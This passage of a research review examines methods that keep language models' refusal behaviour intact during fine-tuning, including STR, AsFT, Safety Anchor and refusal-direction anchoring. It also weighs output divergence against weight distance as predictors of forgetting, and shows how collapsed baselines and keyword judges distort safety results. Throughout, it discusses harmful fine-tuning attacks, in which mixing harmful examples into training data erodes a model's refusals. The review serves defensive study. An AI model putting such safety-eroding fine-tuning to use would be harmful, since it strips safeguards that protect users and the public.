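Buzzega and colleagues also report that Dark Experience Replay finds flatter minima, which would link constraining a model's outputs to the sharpness explanation. When they added random noise to the weights of the trained networks, the loss rose less with their method than with experience replay or function distance regularization. The sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues was also lower with their method.

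Function distance regularization had the sharpest result in the noise test, even though it also keeps outputs on old examples near their earlier values. Restraining outputs therefore doesn't reliably produce flatness. The flatness may instead result from remembering more. The researchers who ran the test computed the Fisher matrix over the training data from all five tasks, so forgotten examples would raise the sum, just as lost refusals could in Guo and colleagues' measurements. They suggest a similar link for one case where function distance regularization failed. STR's penalty can't lower the sharpness of the total loss at the start of fine-tuning anyway.

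### Output divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Recent work suggests that output distance predicts forgetting much better than weight distance does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under both. They settled on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts. This measurement is convenient because it requires no data on the abilities at risk.

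Their main test used a small image network trained to classify handwritten digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained, using a quadratic fit.

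| Change from the starting model | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, summed absolute change | 0.34 |

The distance the weights moved did not reliably predict forgetting, which sometimes followed a small movement and could be absent after a large one. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, runs with different training methods and labels all fell on the same curve.

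Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the distance directly. For the digit task, they calculated which perfectly accurate labelling stayed closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The target distribution therefore probably matters more than the training algorithm, at least in a small network.

The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained this model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting with tests of general ability, not refusal. They say they have no mechanistic explanation for why a larger divergence on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

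Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on data that the model keeps generating as it changes. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its task score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the task score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. The other tests included two safety datasets, so the measured forgetting includes some loss of refusal, although the average doesn't show how much.

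They also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. An explicit restraint may be redundant when a model trains on its own current answers, because these already keep it close to the starting model. Regenerating the supervised data at the start of each pass likewise prevented most of the forgetting. A restraint matters more in STR, which trains on fixed answers written by others.

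#### Divergence and lost knowledge

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that output divergence rose with the loss of factual knowledge in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama models to answer questions about places. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples. With 1,920 examples, it was up to 14 points lower, and the drop was largest when the models had known few of the answers beforehand. As the dataset grew, KL divergence from the pretrained model first fell and then rose, and accuracy declined as the divergence increased.

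Part of this correlation comes from how Ye and colleagues measured it. They measured both quantities on questions the pretrained model usually got right, so a model that now got them wrong must have changed its predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring divergence on one task and forgetting on others.

A second experiment is more useful because Ye and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-3-8B by how much they had changed, then restored the most-changed ones to their original values. The table gives accuracy after training on 1,920 questions that the model had been unable to answer.

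| Weights restored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| 5% | 49.9% |
| 20% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 1.5% |

Restoring a fifth of the weights to their starting values undid over 90% of the total change and improved accuracy by almost ten points. Accuracy also improved on the training data, so most of the change wasn't helping the model learn. This is the best evidence that moving too far from the starting model can harm accuracy as well as older abilities.

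But reducing weight distance can cause a collapse as well as prevent one. Restoring 60% of the weights destroyed the model's accuracy, even though it brought the model closer to the pretrained model than it had been before. The small changes that remained may have been too small to make it answer in the right form, or they may have worked only together with the larger ones. With some of the other training sets, accuracy collapsed at 40%.

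### The random-token result as a test

In Bach and Tran's control experiment, constraining random tokens also made Llama-2 safer after training on Alpaca. This is the most direct evidence that STR works by generic restraint, because constraining random tokens would not help if the effect were entirely specific to refusal. Bach and Tran compare the effect to the regularization used in continual learning, the study of how to learn tasks in sequence without forgetting.

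However, three random tokens may not restrain a model much. With the output matrix frozen, holding three logits in place stops the final hidden state from moving in at most three of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. If fine-tuning moved the hidden state in a random direction, this would remove less than 0.1% of the movement's squared length. The generic explanation therefore works only if fine-tuning moves the hidden state mainly along directions that many tokens' output embeddings share. One of these is the average embedding, but movement along it mostly shifts all logits by the same amount, which doesn't affect refusal directly. In that case, any protection would have to come from the penalty's effect on the shared weights.

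Distance alone doesn't explain some of STR's other results. After training on PureBad, Llama-3 with STR was sometimes safer than the starting model, and staying close to that model doesn't explain an improvement. On Commonsense-15k, plain LoRA lost much of its accuracy while attack success stayed near zero. If distance caused both problems, those models must have moved far on commonsense questions and very little on harmful prompts, so "distance" would mean two different quantities.

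The random-token experiment is too limited to settle the matter because it covered only one model and one dataset, and measured safety but not accuracy. A single random set might happen to include a common word or a token that often appears in refusals, and it can't show how much results vary between sets. With 19 random sets, the refusal tokens would beat all of them by luck only one time in 20.

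The comparison also needs models that are the same distance from the starting model. The same λ can restrain a model by different amounts depending on which tokens are constrained, because training pushes some logits much harder than others. Constraining refusal tokens might therefore protect the model better only because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. A real advantage of refusal tokens could also be hidden if constraining random tokens did equally well by keeping the model even closer.

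A better experiment would adjust λ for each set until all the models had the same KL divergence from the starting model on held-out Alpaca text. It would also include plain LoRA, with the learning rate lowered to reach the same divergence. Matching on harmful prompts would be a mistake, because a small divergence there nearly determines the refusal rate. If generic restraint explains STR, all these models should refuse about equally often. If the choice of words matters, the models with constrained refusal tokens should refuse more often than the others.

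The same matched comparison on Commonsense-15k would test whether distance from the starting model explains the accuracy benefit. If random tokens and a lower learning rate preserved refusal on Alpaca but did not prevent the accuracy collapse on Commonsense-15k, distance could explain at most one of the two benefits.

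## Whether other safety constraints show the same double benefit

No published study appears to have run that matched comparison, but other safety constraints offer an indirect test. If constraining a safety-trained model generally makes fine-tuning more stable, methods that constrain something other than three logits should also raise task accuracy.

Five methods differ in what they constrain. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* constrains the relative probabilities of 50 safety tokens. *AsFT* treats the weight difference between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version as an "alignment direction", and penalizes any part of the update that points elsewhere. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how far the probability of safe answers may fall during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) constrains hidden states along the refusal direction,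 which is the average hidden state on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) constrains only the final hidden state, keeping it near its original value on a few harmful prompts.

The table averages each method's main results and compares them with plain fine-tuning.

| Study | What it constrains | Averaged over | Task accuracy, plain → constrained | Harmful answers, plain → constrained | Evidence on training stability |
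|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Relative probabilities of 50 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, three tasks | 89.1% → 87.6% | 94.8% → 21.2% | Loss curves, almost unchanged on the task |
| *AsFT* | Weight updates outside the alignment direction | Llama-2-7B, four tasks | 63.1% → 65.6% | 35.5% → 6.9% | None reported |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Loss on safe answers | Three models, three tasks | 77.9% → 72.4% | 71.9% → 55.8% | Spread over three seeds, usually larger |
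| Du and colleagues | Hidden states along the refusal direction | Three models, one reasoning task | 72.5% → 72.5% | 67.2% → 42.6% | None reported |
| Lu and colleagues | Final hidden state on eight harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, four tasks | 78.1% → 78.2% | 70.7% → 5.7% | None reported |

The rates of harmful answers are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different prompts and judges. The share of harmful training data also differed. It was half in the experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab, zero in those by Du and colleagues, and 10% in the other three studies.

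All five methods made the models safer, but none raised accuracy by anywhere near STR's 16 points. The largest average gain, 2.5 points for *AsFT*, comes mostly from AlpacaEval, where another model compares the answers with a reference and the win rate rose from 49.8% to 58.9%. On the other three tasks, *AsFT* raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points.

None of these comparisons used a tuned baseline. Each used the same learning rate for every method, between 0.00001 and 0.0002. Most of these rates were well below the best LoRA rates in the sweeps described earlier, so plain LoRA was unlikely to collapse. The results show that these constraints rarely improve a run that is already working, but not whether they would fix one that is failing.

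### Safety gains that leave accuracy alone

Du and colleagues' experiments are the closest to STR's Alpaca experiment because they also used harmless data. They fine-tuned three chat models on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. In every layer, their penalty compares each training token's hidden state with its original value along the refusal direction. The number of correct answers on 500 test problems changed by one in each model, while attack success fell by 32 points in Llama 2, 9 in Llama 3 and 33 in Qwen2.

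Making the penalty about ten times stronger protected refusal better but lowered task accuracy. Du and colleagues avoided this loss by applying the strong penalty only in the first few epochs, when the refusal direction moved most, and then training normally. Attack success fell further, to between 20% and 38%, and accuracy ended two or three problems above plain fine-tuning, which the extra epochs could explain. The pattern also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a gentler start to training can preserve refusal. Du and colleagues call their method stabilizing, but they mean that the refusal direction keeps pointing the same way, which is a form of retention.

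Lu and colleagues constrained even less. Their penalty is the squared change in the final hidden state at the end of each harmful prompt, just before the model starts its answer. If the output matrix is frozen, keeping that state fixed also fixes every logit for the first token of the answer. Unlike STR, the penalty is not applied to the training text. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points on three tasks and rose by 2.0 on AlpacaEval, which is about two answers out of 105. A method that acts directly on harmful prompts can evidently protect refusal without noticeably improving task performance.

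They also tested weight distance as an explanation. When they trained a model on harmful examples while penalizing its distance from the starting weights, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600. The distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, and training on harmless examples without the penalty moved the weights more than twice as far. This is strong evidence that a small weight distance doesn't protect refusal when the data teaches compliance. The evidence is weaker for harmless data, where nothing pushes the model toward a harmful solution near the starting weights.

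*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* adds the parts of its penalty one at a time, which helps show how accuracy and refusal change together. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, with 10% harmful data. HarmBench is a set of harmful prompts.

| Penalty (each row adds to the one above) | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
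|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most safety-relevant tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| A reference that partly ignores the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Less of that reference later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

The biggest improvement came from changing the reference, which was the frozen starting model. On a harmful training example, that model is given a harmful request and the beginning of a compliant answer, and after that beginning it no longer predicts a refusal either. The new reference mixes in the starting model's predictions when it is given the answer without the request. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped far less, preventing eight more harmful answers if the test had 200 prompts, as the percentages suggest.

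The rate of harmful answers ranged from 10.5% to 73.0% across the five penalties, but accuracy varied by no more than 0.8 points. If one quantity controlled both outcomes in these runs, accuracy should have varied more. On clean AG News data, the full method lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. There was almost no safety loss to prevent there, since plain fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 8%.

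### What little they measured of training stability

The loss curves in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* show no stabilizing effect. Cross-entropy on the task examples was nearly the same with and without the penalty. The penalty kept cross-entropy higher on the harmful examples because it prevented the model from learning them.

Entesari and Fazlyab trained with three seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was larger with the constraint than without it in seven of nine combinations of model and task. They don't comment on this difference. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the results give no reason to think that the constraint makes training more repeatable.

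Their constraint is also stricter than it first appears. For each safe answer i in a set of 5,000, let Δℓᵢ be the increase in its negative log-probability since the start of fine-tuning. The aim is that at most a share α of the answers should have an increase above τ. Since counting answers gives no useful gradient, they require instead that

(1/n) Σᵢ max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α

with τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, 1 − βτ is zero, and the condition reduces to an average of max(Δℓᵢ, 0) no greater than 0.005. So the main experiments do limit an average, with improvements counted as zero, even though the case for the method is that averages can hide bad failures. An average increase of 0.005 means that a typical safe answer may become only about half a per cent less likely.

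Such a tight limit may explain the loss of accuracy. Entesari and Fazlyab call this loss modest, which is fair for the two classification tasks, where accuracy never fell by more than about five points. But on the school mathematics problems in GSM8k, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 26.7%.

*AsFT* comes closest to testing whether a safety constraint lets fine-tuning tolerate a wider range of learning rates. Its method kept harmful answers rare over a wider range than SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that add safety examples to the training data. It also worked with any penalty strength from 0.1 to 10, above which accuracy dropped. The wider range of learning rates resembles the tolerance that STR might have, but the comparison measured safety instead of accuracy and did not include plain fine-tuning.

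*AsFT* may also be less specific to safety than its name suggests. Harmful updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, so less than a millionth of their squared length lay along it. If the method uses a single direction, penalizing everything else is almost the same as penalizing the whole update. That would explain why penalizing only movement along the alignment direction had no effect on safety, since there was hardly any to penalize.

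### Double benefits in mathematics

Some individual results do show both benefits, mostly on GSM8k. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on GSM8k with 10% harmful data. Plain training reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the paper's own method, 78.6% for Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first five tokens, and 78.7% for SafeLoRA. All three methods also reduced harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues tried the five-token constraint on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.0% and harmful answers fell from 71.1% to 20.7%.

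SafeLoRA's gain can't come from more stable training, because SafeLoRA only edits the LoRA update after training is finished. In some layers, it projects the update onto the weight difference between the safety-trained and pretrained models. More likely, plain fine-tuning moved the model too far and damaged some of the mathematical ability it already had. Gemma solved 73.5% of the problems before fine-tuning, so it had a lot of ability to lose and little room to improve. The double benefit would then come from retaining that ability, which supports an explanation based on distance from the starting model more than one based on training instability.

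The benefit is not reliable, though. The five-token constraint lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same task from 81.7% to 56.0%. *AsFT* raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75.6% to 78.1%, but harmful answers on HarmBench rose too, from 87% to 95%.

The comparison with the best-chosen baseline comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings by task performance, as an ordinary user would, and only then measure safety. Otherwise a safety result may describe a model that nobody would use. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and kept the most accurate of the 20. They used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout, so even this baseline was only partly tuned.

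Their results allow 16 comparisons between plain LoRA and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety in four, made both worse in five, improved safety but reduced accuracy in six, and improved safety without changing accuracy in one. Some of the differences are tiny. The two largest double benefits were on GSM8k, where accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.1% for Qwen-3-4B and from 76.8% to 81.6% for Qwen-3-8B, and harmful answers became slightly rarer in both. All four double benefits were in Qwen models, and SafeLoRA never made the Llama models more accurate.

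### The theoretical case for a trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, describe the loss of safety as inevitable when a model gains new capability. They analyse two ways of limiting that loss. The first adds a penalty of strength λ for doing badly on a set of safety examples. The second keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the starting model.

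For the first, they prove that the task loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most

λ Σₓ D(x) KL(μ(x) ‖ ν(x))

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and μ(x) and ν(x) are its target answers in the safety data and the task data. If the two datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero and safety doesn't reduce task performance. If the target answer to a prompt is a refusal in one dataset and a compliant answer in the other, the model can't match both.

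This explains why harmful training data is a harder case than commonsense questions, but it doesn't establish that a trade-off is unavoidable. The theorems only give upper bounds on how bad the trade-off can be. As printed, the bound on task loss for the second method also implies a fixed improvement however small the permitted distance is, which can't be true when the weights can barely move.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure refusals either. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and used its loss on Orca as the measure of safety. Training on code, which has little in common with Orca, left a smaller gap in task loss than training on Alpaca did. Limiting the weights held back learning more than the penalty did.

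Any weights that satisfy a constraint are also available to a model without it, so adding a constraint can never lower the best achievable training loss. A constrained model can therefore beat a plain one only if plain training failed to get close to its own best loss, or if a lower training loss didn't translate into better test accuracy. Collapse at a badly chosen learning rate is an example of the first, and the damage to existing mathematical ability is probably an example of the second.

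### How a collapsed baseline creates a double benefit

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on multiple-choice questions at too high a learning rate, and it then answers "B" to everything, including harmful requests. They then train a model with a safety constraint at the same rate, and it works normally. The table gives invented results for 100 four-option test questions and 100 harmful prompts.

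| Model | Correct answers | Unsafe according to a classifier | Unsafe according to a keyword test | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, high learning rate | 25 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Constrained, high learning rate | 68 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Plain, tuned learning rate | 70 | 10 | 13 | 9 |

At the high rate, the constraint seems to add 43 correct answers and remove 31 unsafe ones, but compared with the tuned model, it does almost nothing. The last column is stranger, because preventing the collapse made the model more harmful. The collapsed model never helped anyone do harm, since it could not write a coherent answer.

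Something similar may have happened in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments. One of their baselines was Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the task and training on safe answers while pulling the weights back towards the starting model. The table shows its results on GSM8k when half the data was harmful.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Lisa | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, Lisa |
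|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 63.3% | 29.0% | 63.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 68.1% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 42.7% | 89.4% | 84.8% |

Lisa seems to have a double benefit for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, with accuracy up by almost 22 points, but a severe trade-off for the 4-billion-parameter one. The two cases differ mainly in their baselines. After plain fine-tuning, the larger model solved fewer than half as many problems as the smaller one, which suggests that something had gone wrong with the larger model's training or scoring.

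The apparent accuracy gains may come from how answers are scored. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 18.5% of GSM8k problems according to Entesari and Fazlyab, 45.9% according to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and 73.4% according to *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. Since the model was the same, the gap must come mainly from how each group prompted it and extracted its answers. Entesari and Fazlyab cut replies off after 256 tokens, which could end a long solution before it reached the answer. On AG News, they counted a reply as correct if it contained the right label, and Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% before training. A model that mentioned all four topics in every reply would also score 100%. When a test depends this much on format, a constraint can appear to raise accuracy just by changing how the model phrases its answers.

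### How the judge and the benchmark change the answer

The invented example of 40 unsafe verdicts on "B" resembles a real case, in which Vishnubhotla and colleagues got single-character replies from Qwen-3-4B after training it on ARC's science questions. Llama Guard rated 48.7% of the most accurate plain checkpoint's replies harmful, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA cut this to 5.8%, but it also made the replies more coherent, so the score can't be used to tell how much of the improvement was in safety. One of SafeLoRA's four double benefits, for Qwen-3-8B on ARC, has the same problem. The harmful rate fell from 35.8% to 18.6%, and accuracy rose by three questions out of 389.

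As a safeguard, they recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's replies, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. In their Qwen-3-4B runs, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher rates of harmful replies. However, perplexity can miss some failures, because text that repeats the same phrase is easy to predict.

Their conclusions also depended on the choice of prompts. They combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After training on GSM8k, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the starting model on the SORRY-Bench prompts and more on the prompts drawn from BeaverTails. A researcher who used only one of these two sources would report that fine-tuning had made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which one they used.

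The results also depended on the judge. Llama Guard estimates whether a reply is harmful, while SORRY-Bench's own judge estimates whether the model complied with the request. A reply can comply harmlessly, for example by giving only general information, so the compliance rate was usually higher than the harmfulness rate. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

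Small choices in the set-up add further variation. Fraser and colleagues made seemingly inconsequential changes to fine-tuning and found surprisingly large differences in measured safety. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues' summary of that work, even the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, had a substantial effect. Most of the methods in this section cut harmful answers by tens of points, so this variation is unlikely to erase their safety benefits. Accuracy gains of one or two points from a single run are much less certain.

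Keyword tests fail differently from classifiers. They look only for refusal phrases, so they count "B", an empty reply or random characters as compliance. This exaggerates both the harmfulness of a collapsed baseline and the benefit of preventing the collapse. But if the broken model keeps repeating "I cannot", a keyword test scores it as perfectly safe, and a constraint that restores normal writing can seem to make the model less safe. The test could then hide a real double benefit or make it look like a trade-off.

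How to interpret plain LoRA's near-zero attack success on Commonsense-15k also depends on the type of test. If the rate came from a keyword test, almost every reply to a harmful prompt must have contained a refusal phrase, so the model wasn't just answering with option labels. If it came from a classifier, the model could have been doing that.
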